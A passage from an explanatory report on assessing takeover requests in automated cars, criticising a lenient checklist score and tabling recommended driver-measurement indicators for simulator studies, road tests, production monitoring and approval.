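This scoring is lenient on small categories. The last category has only one item, so it can never be "not acceptable". A car whose drivers do not understand the takeover request would still be "satisfactory" on mutual understanding if the drivers could confirm that they were ready. A system could be "satisfactory" in all six categories while failing one item in each, or six of the 16 items.

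Most items also describe the car's features rather than what drivers do with them. One item is a red warning in urgent situations, but in the experiment by el Jouhri and colleagues, drivers rated a warning with red light as more stressful than a sound alone. An expert can't detect that stress by ticking "yes". The item on understanding the request is the exception, since the checklist includes drivers' error rate as a way to measure it. The checklist is useful for finding missing features before a carmaker pays for a study with drivers.

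For an approval or a consumer rating, the primary indicator should be the share of ordinary, untrained drivers whose first takeover endangers someone, meaning that trained raters give it a TOC score of 7 or worse. As a check, the assessor should ask drivers straight afterwards what the car had asked them to do and who was driving at each point. If a driver avoided the van without understanding the request, the assessor should count the takeover as a failure, because the driver was lucky. Even if none of 60 drivers endangers anyone, the true share could still be about 5%, which is a reason to continue monitoring after the car goes on sale.

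### The five choices side by side

| Purpose | Primary indicator | Check | What to avoid | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two takeover requests in a simulator | Raw TLX for the seconds from the request to steady driving | Lane changes without a mirror glance | Heart rate variability during the takeover | Seven seconds contain too few heartbeats |
| Effect of a non-driving task on readiness | Response time in the detection response task before the request | Share of time looking at the road | One workload rating after the takeover | Drivers mix the task with the manoeuvre |
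| Road test with a prototype | Required glances before the first input, coded from video | Spoken workload rating once the car is steady | Pupil size and wristbands | Changing light and hand movements distort them |
| Monitoring drivers in production cars | Eyelid closure from a camera | Response to a prompt | Steering-based drowsiness detection | The driver is not steering |
| Approval or consumer information | Share of first takeovers with a TOC score of 7 or worse | Questions about what the request meant | A checklist or a weighted total on its own | Good features or comfort can hide dangerous takeovers |
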